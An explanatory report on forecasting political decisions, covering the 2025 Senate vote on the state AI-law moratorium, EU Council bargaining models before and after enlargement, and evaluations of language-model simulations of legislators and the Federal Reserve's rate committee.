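| Every senator votes with their party | 47 | Survives |
| The two most moderate Republicans also vote to strike | 49 | Survives |
| The three Republicans with public concerns vote to strike instead | 50 | Survives unless one more vote changes |
| Actual result on July 1 | 99 | Removed |

A prediction based on senators' usual left–right positions would have picked the wrong Republican dissenters. In that day's votes on health care and clean energy, the Republicans who sided with Democrats were moderates such as Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski (Congressional Record, 2025). But Blackburn, Hawley and Johnson, who opposed the moratorium, were among only 21 senators who voted to end wind and solar tax credits sooner. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected to the moratorium because they thought their states already had valuable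 AI rules, while others feared for their states' internet grants. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed it, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement by Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

A good process model would also have included the next stage, in which the House had to approve the Senate's changes. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a House Republican, said she was "100 percent opposed" to the moratorium. Republicans could lose only three of their own votes in either chamber on the whole bill, so their leaders had a reason to drop anything that might lose them votes. IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium* reported that Vice President JD Vance, who could break a tie in the Senate, said in June that he didn't expect the moratorium to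 survive. His forecast was correct, and it was a real forecast, unlike those in the table.

The odds then changed twice more. A few days after her first ruling, the parliamentarian made clear that the condition could apply only to a new $500 million fund, not to the existing $42 billion broadband program (Axios, *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, 2025). This should have reassured senators worried about grants. Blackburn and Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for some state laws, such as those on children's online safety, but the agreement collapsed a few hours before the vote. Cruz told the Senate that it "would have passed easily." If he was right, a five-year moratorium would have been a good forecast that morning.

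None of these forecasts comes close to the 99–1 vote. Cruz withdrew the compromise, noted that many colleagues would rather not vote on the issue, and suggested removing the moratorium by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions. Blackburn insisted on a roll call. Senators who had supported the moratorium now had little to gain by defending it in public. Cruz himself voted to strike it, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voted no.

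The party-line forecast was therefore right about 48 of the 100 senators: the 47 on the Democratic side and Tillis. Later that day, it would have been right about all 100 in a vote on wind and solar credits. The 99–1 result is also a poor guide to senators' views on state AI laws. An analyst who took it at face value would have concluded that almost no Republican wanted to block those laws, and been surprised when Republican lawmakers tried again in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

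### The same dispute under new control

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The draft shares much of its vocabulary with the 2025 moratorium, so a model that uses only the text might predict similar votes. Its bipartisan sponsorship is a better sign that it was a different kind of proposal, although a safety group still complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

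Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. From January 2027, Republicans can no longer pass a moratorium on their own through a budget bill. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concludes that the result upended Republican plans to override state laws. The pivotal politics and gatekeeping models both support that conclusion for a party-line bill, but a compromise like Obernolte and Trahan's could still pass.

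Stricter federal rules are harder to predict. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats plan bills on independent testing of advanced AI systems, AI companies' liability and the effect of data centers on electricity prices. Their leaders will decide which bills get a vote, so a gatekeeping model predicts many more votes on such bills than in the previous Congress. Few bills of this kind reached the floor in 2025 and 2026, so a model trained only on votes from those years would have few examples of them and no voting records for the new members.

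The pivot model gives new laws a much lower chance. If the Democrats gained seven Senate seats and lost none, they would have 54. They would then need six Republicans to end a filibuster. President Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI, and overriding a veto would take thirteen Republican senators and two-thirds of the House. Someone who counted how often recent Congresses had restricted AI would also predict failure, so another two years without a law would do little to show which method is better.

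Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect. He argues that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. In the pivot model, the crisis would have to win over the 67th senator, not just the median. Mills also notes that Democrats could add AI rules to the routine bills that Congress has to pass every year. A senator who prefers today's AI rules may then accept stricter ones if rejecting the bill would shut down the government.

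## European Union lawmaking before and after enlargement

Ten countries joined the European Union in May 2004, and Romania and Bulgaria followed in 2007. The Council, in which ministers from the member governments negotiate EU laws, grew from 15 members to 27. Political scientists had just tested several process models on laws from before the enlargement, so they could check whether the same models still worked for the larger Council.

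Most EU laws start as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Under the *consultation* procedure, the European Parliament gives an opinion that the Council, made up of national ministers, can ignore. Under *codecision*, the Council and the Parliament must both agree. Depending on the subject, the Council needs either unanimity or a *qualified majority*, which before 2004 meant about five-sevenths of the votes, with more votes for larger countries. But ministers usually keep negotiating until nobody objects, even when a qualified majority would be enough. Their votes are therefore much weaker evidence of individual preferences than roll calls in the US Congress.

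### Positions from interviews

*The European Union Decides* (2006) draws on interviews with experts who had followed the negotiations closely, many of them as participants. It covers 66 Commission proposals, split into 162 disputed issues, such as the health warnings on tobacco products. On each issue, the experts put the two most extreme positions at 0 and 100 and placed the other governments, the Commission and the Parliament on the same scale. They also rated the issue's salience, or how much it mattered to each actor. Finally, they placed the outcome on the scale, along with the *reference point*, which is what would have happened without an agreement and is usually the existing policy.

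Alliances in the Council shift from one issue to the next. *Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén 2006), the book's concluding chapter, reports that a single dimension accounts for only a third of the variation in the actors' positions. While a US senator's ideal point is a fair guide to her vote on the next bill, a government's position on tobacco labels is little help in predicting its position on fishing. Forecasters of EU laws therefore have to find out the actors' positions again for every issue.

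### From positions to an outcome

The *compromise model* adds each actor's power to the salience-weighted average described earlier:

predicted outcome = Σ (power × salience × position) / Σ (power × salience).

Researchers usually measure power with the Shapley–Shubik index, which is based on how often an actor turns a losing coalition into a winning one. When the Council decides unanimously, every government has the same score. In *Power in the European Union*, Golub (2020) reports that under the consultation procedure with qualified majority voting before 2004, France scored 34 and Luxembourg 7, on a scale where the Commission scored 100.

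Suppose three governments want 0, 50 and 100. Each has a power of 0.5, and their saliences are 80, 24 and 36, so their weights are 40, 12 and 18. The predicted outcome is (0 + 600 + 1,800) / 70 = 34.3. If a fourth government with a weight of 20 joins and also wants 100, the prediction rises to 4,400 / 90 = 48.9.

The average has some basis in game theory. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains compared with no agreement. Suppose each actor loses C if negotiations fail and d² if the outcome is at distance d from its position, so that it gains C − d² from a deal. If C is very large, the logarithm of this gain is close to log C − d²/C, so maximizing the product of the gains is nearly the same as minimizing the sum of the squared distances. The average minimizes that sum. The same reasoning, with actors weighted by power and salience, leads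 to the compromise model, as Christopher Achen showed in an earlier chapter of the book.

*Procedural models* start instead from the legal rules on who can propose, amend and block a law, and the analyst works backward from the last move. Suppose the three governments each have one vote, existing policy is at 0, and the Commission wants 80. The last move is the Council's vote, in which each government compares the proposal with existing policy, like the senators in the pivot model. The governments at 50 and 100 both prefer 80 to 0, so if two votes are enough, the Commission can propose 80 and get it. The Council could amend the proposal only unanimously, and the governments at 0 and 100 would want to move it in opposite directions. If the proposal needs all three votes, the government at 0 blocks any change to existing policy.

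This table shows what each model predicts when a fourth government joins and a qualified majority becomes three votes out of four. For simplicity, the average excludes the Commission.

| Model | Original three | Newcomer at 100 | Newcomer at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 34.3 | 48.9 | 28.9 |
| Procedural, qualified majority | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Procedural, unanimity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A newcomer changes the average unless its position equals the average. In the procedural model, a newcomer at 100 changes nothing, because the pivotal member is still the government at 50. A newcomer at 10 becomes the pivotal member and accepts nothing above 20, so the prediction falls by 60 points.

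The rules can also be read in more than one way. Schneider and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether the Council or the Parliament moves first under codecision, and each reading gives a different model.

The *challenge model*, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed in the 1980s, treats politics as a series of confrontations between pairs of actors. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, describes how one actor decides whether to challenge another. The rival's salience, s, serves as the probability that it will resist. If it resists, the challenger wins with probability p, which depends on both sides' power and on the support they expect from others. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the value of a challenge is

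s × p + (1 − s).

With s = 0.6 and p = 0.5, a challenge is worth 0.7. If the actor waits instead, the model assigns a 50% chance that nothing changes, which might be worth 0.5 to the actor, and a 50% chance that the rival moves anyway. If that move would bring the rival closer and be worth 0.7, waiting is worth 0.6, so the actor challenges. If the rival cared more, with s = 0.9, a challenge would be worth only 0.55 and the actor would wait. The analyst repeats the calculation for every pair of actors.

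Stanley Feder, who evaluated this model for the CIA, found it about 90% accurate, and Bueno de Mesquita cites more than 1,700 cases. But he concedes that most of the published assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. Kesten Green, a critic, pointed out that the analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. But Feder also found that the model predicted the exact outcome about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts.

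### The contest before enlargement

In the book's contest, the bargaining models did best and the purely procedural models did worst. Models that combined the two came in between, and they did worse the more procedure they included. The compromise model had the lowest errors. The challenge model did only slightly better than the procedural models, although it had matched or beaten the compromise model in a smaller test in 1994. Schneider and colleagues attribute that earlier result to luck.

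Bueno de Mesquita later recalculated some of the errors on all 162 issues:

| Forecast | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Compromise model, power from the voting rules | 23.7 |
| Compromise model, everyone equally powerful | 22.5 |
| Median position | 28.2 |
| Challenge model | 30.0 |

He argues that his model is meant for coercive politics and that the EU is unusually cooperative. To test this, he chose 37 issues with no agreed policy to fall back on, where he expected more conflict. The challenge model's error there was still 28.2 points, compared with 19.7 for the compromise model. He also introduced a new model that adds an input for how firmly each actor sticks to its position. On nine issues with data on this, its average error was 8.9, compared with 11.8 for the compromise model. On the 162 issues without such data, he gave every actor the same value, and the new model did about as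 well as the compromise model.

Schneider and colleagues explain the results by a norm of consensus that is stronger than the legal voting rule. A procedural model treats each law as a single game in which each actor takes as much as it can. But governments meet repeatedly and their alliances shift, so they may need help next month from a minister they outvote today. Governments therefore make concessions even to those they could legally ignore. The norm differs from a universal veto because it leads governments to compromise. In the example above, a government that used its veto would keep policy at 0, while one that followed the norm would accept 34.

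Dutch diplomats described a leader invoking such a norm. In December 2004 Cyprus, a member for seven months, opposed a settlement on starting membership talks with Turkey. The French president, Jacques Chirac, told the Cypriot president that this was "not the way we do business in the EU," and Cyprus gave way.

A model with an average error of 23 points is still a poor guide to the wording of a law. If outcomes were spread evenly from 0 to 100, always guessing 50 would be off by 25 on average. The real outcomes were harder to guess because many issues offered only two options, placed at 0 and 100, so a guess of 50 was always off by 50. On those issues, a weighted average of positions can't be exactly right if the governments disagree. If the average is 70 and the outcome is 100, the model is off by 30 even though its estimate was closer to the correct option.

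In *Evaluating political decision-making models*, another chapter of the book, Achen scored the models and also tried a much simpler forecast, the unweighted average of everyone's positions. Golub reports that this average was as accurate as the compromise model. So the information about power and salience, most of what the model adds to the positions, didn't improve the forecasts.

Golub searched for better measures of power with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many sets of power scores, keeps the ones with the lowest errors, and recombines and alters them over many generations. This reduced the compromise model's error by 12% to 68%, depending on the procedure. But the largest reduction came from fitting 17 scores to 12 issues, and Golub measured the errors on the same issues he had used to choose the scores. In the best-fitting scores for codecision with a qualified majority,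 France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had no power, while Sweden scored 100 and Ireland 95. Golub thinks these results may point to problems with the model or the data. Scores like these are correlations with past outcomes, even though they are used in a process model, so a forecaster would have little reason to trust them after a change in membership.

The contest also included only proposals that led to a decision, leaving out those the Commission withdrew and those still stuck when the researchers collected their data. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made EU lawmaking look more consensual than it is.

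### From 15 governments to 27

Many observers expected enlargement to make agreement harder. Fifteen governments form 105 possible pairs and 25 form 300, so it takes much longer for all of them to consult each other. Schneider and colleagues worried more about informal norms, which are harder to enforce in a larger group, than about the formal rules.

*Comparing European Union Decision-Making before and after Eastern Enlargement* (Hertz and Leuffen, 2010) tested whether enlargement changed how accurately the models predicted decisions. Hertz and Leuffen drew on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued in 1908 that groups rely more on law and less on custom as they grow. If ministers responded to enlargement by relying more on the formal rules, the compromise model should have become less accurate and the procedural model more accurate. Hertz and Leuffen compared the models' errors on 114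 of the older issues and 90 issues from laws adopted after May 2004.

| Issues (number before, after) | Compromise, before | Compromise, after | Procedural, before | Procedural, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (114, 90) | 23.4 | 24.8 | 32.4 | 33.4 |
| Qualified majority (84, 78) | 25.6 | 24.7 | 33.1 | 31.6 |
| Unanimity (30, 12) | 17.4 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 44.9 |

Overall, both models did slightly worse after enlargement, and the gap between them stayed about the same. The change could easily be due to chance. In Bueno de Mesquita's data, the compromise model's errors have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With samples of this size, the difference between the two periods has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The observed difference is 1.4 points. The real uncertainty is greater, because several issues often came from the same law.

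On the issues that required unanimity, the errors rose by about half. But there were only 12 such issues after enlargement, and by the same rough calculation the compromise model's increase of 8.5 points is less than one standard error. If the increase is real, it might mean that a larger group finds it harder to compromise when any member can block a decision. Hertz and Leuffen suggest another explanation. The Treaty of Nice had moved some subjects from unanimity to qualified majority voting, so the issues that still required unanimity may have been of a different kind.

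The results by subject are just as uneven. The compromise model's error on fisheries rose from 13 to 30 points, while its error on agriculture fell from 27 to 21. Neither change is easy to interpret, because each figure comes from only 14 to 30 issues.

Outcomes were also somewhat closer to the reference point after enlargement, at an average distance of 45.5 points, down from 50.5. Hertz and Leuffen take this as a sign that the EU had become less able to change existing policy. These distances are also the errors of a baseline that always predicts the reference point, so the baseline improved after enlargement, but it still did far worse than either model. It would have done better if the data had included proposals that failed.

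Voting records also suggest that the norm of consensus survived. Hertz and Leuffen cite two studies of Council votes, by Sara Hagemann and Mikko Mattila, that found no increase in contested voting after 2004. Hagemann found only a slight increase in the formal statements that governments use to criticize a decision. Enlargement therefore seems to have changed the Council's composition but had little effect on its norms. As predicted, a process model worked about as well after the new members joined as it had before.

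### Positions collected after the event

A forecaster in the spring of 2004 could not have produced these results, because the models used positions that researchers collected after enlargement. Hertz and Leuffen conducted their own interviews in 2009, about laws the EU had already adopted. The models therefore took the new members' positions and saliences on each issue as given and only combined them. The test is good evidence about whether the decision rule still worked, but it doesn't show how well anyone could have predicted what Poland or Estonia would want.

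Interviewing experts after a decision may also make a model look more accurate than it is. An expert who knows that a government lost may remember it as less interested in the issue than it was. That would lower the government's weight in the model and move the predicted outcome toward the real one.

The data on new members were also thinner, with positions missing in 31% of cases compared with 18% for old members. Hertz and Leuffen treated a government with no recorded position or salience as indifferent, which removes it from the weighted average. This may often be right, since new members' average salience was lower, at 47 compared with 57. But if the experts didn't know what a new member wanted, leaving it out could distort the forecast. In the earlier example, ignoring the new member at 100 would give a prediction of 34 instead of 49.

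Errors of this kind partly cancel out in an average unless they all point the same way. Suppose 12 newcomers share 30% of the total weight equally, and a forecaster typically misplaces each by 30 points. If the errors are independent, they will typically throw the forecast off by only 2.6 points. If the forecaster places all 12 too high by 30 points, the forecast will be off by 9. So a forecaster might have done reasonably well in 2004 by guessing the newcomers' positions from those of similar countries. Robert Thomson, one of the editors of *The European Union Decides*, later found that the new members tended to side with the southern ones on redistribution, but nobody could have been sure of this beforehand.

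Thomson's *Resolving controversy in the European Union*, which became a book of the same name in 2011, compared the models on a larger set of 331 issues from 125 proposals between 1999 and 2009. The compromise model again beat the procedural models, according to Golub, and the plain average of positions was again among the most accurate forecasts. These results agree with Hertz and Leuffen's but don't independently confirm them, because the two studies share the data from before enlargement and Thomson supplied 70 of the 120 later issues that Hertz and Leuffen started with.

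### Could noisy data explain why averages win?

The models' ranking may depend more on measurement than on how ministers bargain. Junge and Koenig (2007) had already urged researchers to specify the actors' preferences more accurately, and Slapin's *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* used this concern to challenge the results directly. Experts' placements are never exact, but averaging cancels much of the error. If each position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 8 points, the plain average of 15 governments has an error of 8/√15, or about 2 points. A procedural model's prediction may depend on a single government's position, and it can be off by twice the error in that position. In the earlier example, the government at 10 would accept anything up to 20. If the experts had put it at 18, the prediction would have been 36 instead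 of 20.

Slapin used simulated negotiations to show how serious measurement error could be. In each of 150 issues, one player proposed a policy and the other could only accept or reject it, so a procedural model was correct by design. He added random errors to the positions and outcomes, then entered the predictions of the procedural model and the Nash bargaining solution into a regression to see which explained the outcomes better. With errors of 2 points, the procedural model always did better. With errors of 4 points it did better in 77% of the simulations, and with errors of 8 points in fewer than 2%.

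Measurement error also biases estimates of power. Slapin simulated negotiations in which the Parliament and a seven-member Council had equal influence, again with errors of 8 points. The regression made the Council appear more powerful 92% of the time, because its position was an average of seven estimates and so contained less error than the Parliament's, which was a single estimate.

Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) reply in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error* that Slapin's results depend on an unrealistic assumption about how preferences are distributed. His first simulation always placed existing policy at 0, one player between 0 and 60, and the other between 40 and 100. Leinaweaver and Thomson simulated data that looked more like real EU negotiations and found that if the procedural model had been correct, it would have made the most accurate predictions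 even with large errors in the data.

Leinaweaver and Thomson's test is also closer to the original contest, which compared the models' average prediction errors. A regression can give more weight to the wrong model without showing which model's predictions are closer to the outcomes. Their reply therefore makes it less likely that noise alone produced a gap as large as the 9 points in Hertz and Leuffen's data. But both sides had to assume how much error the experts' placements contained, since the placements came without any measure of uncertainty. Leinaweaver and Thomson don't recommend discarding procedural models.

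### The cost of no agreement

Procedural models may also do badly because researchers misjudge what would happen if talks failed. Franchino and Mariotto (2022), in *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms*, studied negotiations between 1997 and 2013 on the EU's rules for national budgets and deficits. Failure would have been very damaging, especially during the debt crisis that began around 2010, when it could have delayed bailouts and put the euro at risk.

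On 35 disputed issues, the compromise model's average error was 18 points, compared with 31 for a procedural model that used existing policy as the reference point. Franchino and Mariotto then assumed that failure to agree was so damaging that no government would block a deal just because it preferred existing policy on a single issue. This reduced the procedural model's error to 20 points, but that model remained more sensitive than the compromise model to errors in the position data.

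The government at 10 in the earlier example shows why the assumption matters. With existing policy at 0, it rejects anything above 20. But if a breakdown would be as bad for it as a policy 70 points from its own position, it will accept anything up to 80, and the Commission gets what it wants. The members, their positions and the voting rule are the same in both cases. A forecaster who ignored the harm from a breakdown would get the outcome wrong by 60 points, and might conclude that the government had changed its mind or that the Council had stopped following its own rules. Deadlines can also make a breakdown more harmful, as when EU lawmakers postponed parts of the AI Act that would otherwise have taken effect on the original dates.

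## Language models that play the part of the deciders

The EU bargaining models needed experts to place every government on every issue, usually after the event. A language model can read a member's biography, speeches and past votes, then answer a new question in that member's place, so it might supply the missing positions in advance. Most simulations of this kind follow the same steps:

1. Write a profile of each member.
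2. Give the model one profile at a time, together with the proposal and some background.
3. Ask for a vote. In some simulations, the members first read one another's statements and can change their minds.
4. Add up the votes under the institution's rule.

The researchers usually don't train the model on the institution's past decisions. When a member leaves, they only have to write a new profile.

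### Simulating two legislatures

*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2025) used a language model to simulate 432 members of the US House of Representatives. Each member's profile lists facts such as party, committees, home district and sponsored bills, plus 20 past votes. The model evaluates the bill in light of the member's own judgment, the district's wishes and the party's line. Simulated leaders, such as the Speaker and the relevant committee's chair, vote first, and the other members see those votes before casting their own.

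The researchers sorted the House's votes from 2021 onward by date. They made the earliest 20%, 40% or 60% available for training and tested every method on later votes. The table shows the share of votes each method predicted correctly.

| Method | 20% for training | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal-point model that reads bill texts | 80.9% | 82.2% | 86.1% |
| Best trained model | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% |
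| Simulation using Llama 3 | 85.9% | 85.7% | 87.7% |
| Simulation using GPT-4o mini | 91.8% | 91.3% | 92.1% |

The simulation's lead over the best trained model almost disappeared once that model had enough data, and the Llama version never led. Li and colleagues don't report how accurate always guessing "yes" would have been. It may have been quite accurate, because the simulation still got 78.6% right without any profiles. One of the votes they discuss was on a commemorative coin for the Marine Corps, the sort of bill that Kornilova and her coauthors left out of their test because almost nobody opposes it.

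Li and colleagues suggest that their method suits newly elected legislators, because it did well when little training data was available. But every simulated member's profile included 20 past votes. When the researchers removed those votes, accuracy fell to 83.4%, below the best trained model. Accuracy may be even lower for newcomers, who wouldn't have sponsored any bills either.

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, simulated 710 members in 47 important votes from 2024. They gave their models only basic facts about each member, such as name, age, country, national party and European political group, and no past votes. They described each proposal using speeches from the debate, with the names of speakers and parties removed.

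The best model had a weighted F1 score of 0.793. Like the macro-F1 in Zambrano's study of French judges, this averages the F1 scores for each possible vote (for, against or abstain), but it gives common votes more weight and runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. About 77% of the real votes were "for," so a baseline that always predicts "for" is right 77% of the time and finds every "for" vote. F1 is twice the product of these two shares divided by their sum, so the baseline's F1 for "for" votes is 2 × 0.77 × 1 / (0.77 + 1) = 0.87. It scores zero on the other two votes, so its weighted F1 is 0.77 × 0.87, or about 0.67. The model clearly beat this baseline, but its 0.793 doesn't mean that it got 79% of votes right, because weighted F1 can differ from accuracy, as it does for the baseline.

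Most of the gain from the profiles came from the members' national party. A smaller model scored 0.681 with only their names, 0.722 with names and national party, and 0.728 with every attribute.

### Simulating a committee that sets interest rates

Several groups have used language models to simulate the Federal Open Market Committee, whose twelve voting members set the main US interest rate at eight scheduled meetings a year. The committee suits simulation because its members speak often in public and every meeting ends in a decision that is easy to compare with a prediction.

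*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) simulated five of the participants in the Federal Reserve's 2018 meetings, along with an economist and a lawyer. The simulated members used an internal staff report that the Federal Reserve releases only after five years, so no outsider could have made these forecasts at the time. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulated three typical members, such as a "regional pragmatist," instead of individual ones.

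In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) built profiles of 17 current participants. They asked each simulated member 30 questions about monetary policy, placed the answers on a scale from favoring lower rates to favoring higher ones, and averaged them. A simple classifier, fitted to earlier meetings, turned the average into a forecast. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulated all twelve voters. The simulated members discuss the economy, state the rate they want and vote on the chair's proposal.

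| Simulation | Period | Decisions correct | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seok and colleagues | 2018 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Hou and colleagues | 2023–24 | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Helm and Dassori | 2022–25 | 22 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 2000–June 2026 | 198 of 218 | 144 of 218 |

All four beat the constant guess, but there are harder baselines. Predicting that each meeting would repeat the previous meeting's decision would have been right for 25 of Helm and Dassori's 32 meetings, three more than their index got right. Hou and colleagues gave their simulated members the odds of each decision implied by futures prices. Just before a meeting, those odds are often a good forecast by themselves, but Hou and colleagues don't report how well they would have done alone.

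Kazinnik and Sinclair also skipped the discussion and fed their simulated members' initial opinions directly into a conventional mathematical model of committee voting. This model got 93% of decisions right, compared with 91% for the full simulation. The discussion therefore didn't improve the forecasts, and most of the accuracy came from the opinions members formed beforehand.

### Process model or correlational predictor?

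These programs look like process models because they represent the members, give them a question and apply a decision rule. Hou and colleagues contrast their program with "an isolated statistical mapping." *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025), which describes another simulation of the Fed's committee, criticizes earlier methods for leaving out how members' beliefs form and change.

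In the most important step, a language model trained on an enormous amount of text turns a member's profile and a proposal into a vote. Anyone can inspect the formula for that step in the spatial voting model, but it is harder to tell what a language model is using, which might be the member's aims, a party label or a memory of what happened. If it uses only the party label, the simulation is much like Katz and colleagues' random forest, which predicts votes from correlations and then counts them. Four tests would help to distinguish these possibilities: using only decisions made after the model's training data end, removing names, swapping a member, and changing the voting rule.

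### Decisions the model could not have read about

There is a serious risk that a model will recall past decisions rather than predict them. Kazinnik and Sinclair asked GPT-4o, the model behind their simulation, what the Fed had decided at each meeting, without giving it any economic data. It named the correct rate change for 97.2% of meetings.

They argue that the simulation doesn't depend on this memory. Nine of its ten largest errors were for meetings whose outcomes the model could recall, such as the emergency cut of March 2020. Its average error was also about the same before and after October 2023, when the model's training data end. But the before-and-after comparison looks different with a baseline. The last column below is calculated from the size of the Fed's actual rate changes.

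| Meetings | Simulation's average error | Error of always predicting "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| 196 before the cutoff | 0.082 points | 0.131 points |
| 22 after the cutoff | 0.091 points | 0.080 points |

The simulation's advantage disappeared after the cutoff. Its forecasts aren't rounded to quarter points, so it has small errors even when it correctly predicts no change, but this was also true before the cutoff. It predicted the direction of 18 of the last 23 decisions correctly, compared with 17 for always guessing "no change." Helm and Dassori likewise found that their index only matched the constant guess after its model's cutoff. The later period has just six rate changes, so the simulation may have been unlucky, but these results give little reason to expect its earlier accuracy to continue.

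Each of Kazinnik and Sinclair's forecasts also starts from the actual rate and statement from the previous meeting. Holm-Hadulla (2026), in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, notes that an earlier version was much less accurate when tested without this information.

Forecasts made before the decision are the best protection against a model simply recalling the outcome. *Faux Fed, Real Stakes*, from the Columbian College of Arts and Sciences, reports that Sinclair ran the simulation hours before the July 2025 meeting and that its decision nearly matched the real one. In April 2026 she and Kazinnik recorded forecasts of a small cut at that month's meeting and a small rise by June. The Fed left rates unchanged both times. A corrected version of the program gets both meetings right, but Sinclair and Kazinnik knew the outcomes when they reported it.

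Background documents can also give a model information that was not yet public at the time it is predicting. The Fed publishes transcripts of its meetings after five years. When Helm and Dassori let their simulated members read each transcript from the date of the meeting instead of the date of its release, accuracy rose from 69% to 75%. This resembles the leakage from judgment texts in the studies of courts.

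The European Parliament simulation did better on this test. Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama 3 because its stated training cutoff came before the earliest vote they studied, and the model still beat the baseline comfortably. They couldn't verify the cutoff, and the training data may have included text about similar proposals, but if the stated date is right, the model can't have memorized most of these results.

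### Removing the names

When Li and colleagues replaced legislators' names and bill numbers with random numbers, accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.8%. When they instead swapped the names of legislators with different views, accuracy fell to 90.1%. The model's predictions therefore depended mainly on the profiles rather than the names.

This doesn't rule out the model recalling votes from its training data. It could still read the bill, and a birthplace and a list of committees may be enough to identify a member of Congress. GPT-4o mini's training data run to late 2023, so they cover the entire 2021–22 Congress. The researchers also took background facts from the March 2024 versions of Wikipedia pages, which postdate many of the votes.

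Kreutner and colleagues also tested a model by giving it only each member's name. Its score of 0.681 was barely above the baseline, so the names alone helped little. But they ran this test only on a small model, and a larger one may have learned more about individual politicians.

### Swapping members and changing the rule

Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated a rate-setting committee in an imagined economy with high inflation and rising unemployment, then replaced four of its twelve voters with historical members. The committee raised rates by 0.43 percentage points over four meetings when the replacements had favored higher rates, and cut them by 1.24 points when the replacements had favored lower rates. Membership therefore changes the simulation's decisions, but no real committee with those members has faced that economy, so nobody knows whether the effect is the right size.

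The profile of a newcomer can also be hard to write. Kevin Warsh, whom the Trump administration nominated as Fed chair in January 2026, had long warned about inflation but had recently argued for rate cuts. In an earlier version of the simulation, the simulated Warsh was among the members who favored lower rates. With a more detailed profile, he favored leaving rates unchanged, a difference of about a quarter of a point, which is the usual size of a rate change.

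Four regional bank presidents usually gain a vote each January and four others lose theirs, which makes a better test possible. Researchers could simulate each year's first meetings with the old members and again with the new ones, then see which predictions were closer to the actual decisions. None of these studies reports doing so. Helm and Dassori's results suggest that the difference might be small. Their index predicted 22 of 32 decisions correctly whether it averaged all the participants or used only the chair, and 23 when it used only those with a vote.

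Changing the voting rule made little difference in ordinary times. Kazinnik and Sinclair recalculated all 218 decisions under several rules, including unanimity, and the average error stayed between 0.082 and 0.087 points, as we should expect from a committee whose members mostly agree. The rule mattered more when the researchers made the chair propose a full-point cut to please the president. Most of the other members voted no, so the rate was set at the committee's median, the fallback the researchers had programmed.

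*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) changed more of the process. It ran 100 fictional bills through a simulated legislature and switched off one part at a time. Removing party discipline changed whether a bill became law in 29% of cases, and removing the committee stage did so in 18%. But party discipline raised the share of bills enacted by 20 percentage points with one language model and lowered it by 12 with another. The paper didn't compare this part of the simulation with real votes, so we can't tell which model is closer to the truth.

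None of these studies has tested a simulation on a real change in voting rules or norms. Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation might do badly on a norm change because they set the threshold for dissent to match the historical dissent rate of roughly 4% to 8%. The simulation can still produce more dissents when the committee is more divided, but if members became more willing to dissent without disagreeing more, someone would have to notice and adjust the threshold.

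### Too much agreement, and a lean of their own

In the simulation of the July 2025 Fed meeting, the committee agreed unanimously, but at the real meeting two governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, dissented in favor of a cut. Holm-Hadulla points out that every simulated member receives the same information, whereas real members may follow different sources and so start from different beliefs. Discussion also reduces disagreement among the simulated members. When Kazinnik and Sinclair removed either the chair's opening remarks or the round of statements on the economy, dissent rose by about 40%.

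In Kreutner and colleagues' simulation of the European Parliament, the excess agreement was modest. The median variation in votes within a party was 0.11, compared with 0.13 in reality. Seok and colleagues had the opposite problem. Some of their simulated members voted differently from their real counterparts in at least half of the meetings. The simulated committee still reached the right decision in six of eight meetings, so a correct outcome is weak evidence that the members are realistic.

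Language models also have political leanings that a profile may not fully override. Without a profile, the larger Llama model supported 43 of the 47 European proposals, and its votes were closest to those of the center-left and liberal groups. With profiles, it predicted those groups and the Greens best and did worst on the far left and the right. It almost never predicted an abstention, though opposition groups often abstain for tactical reasons.

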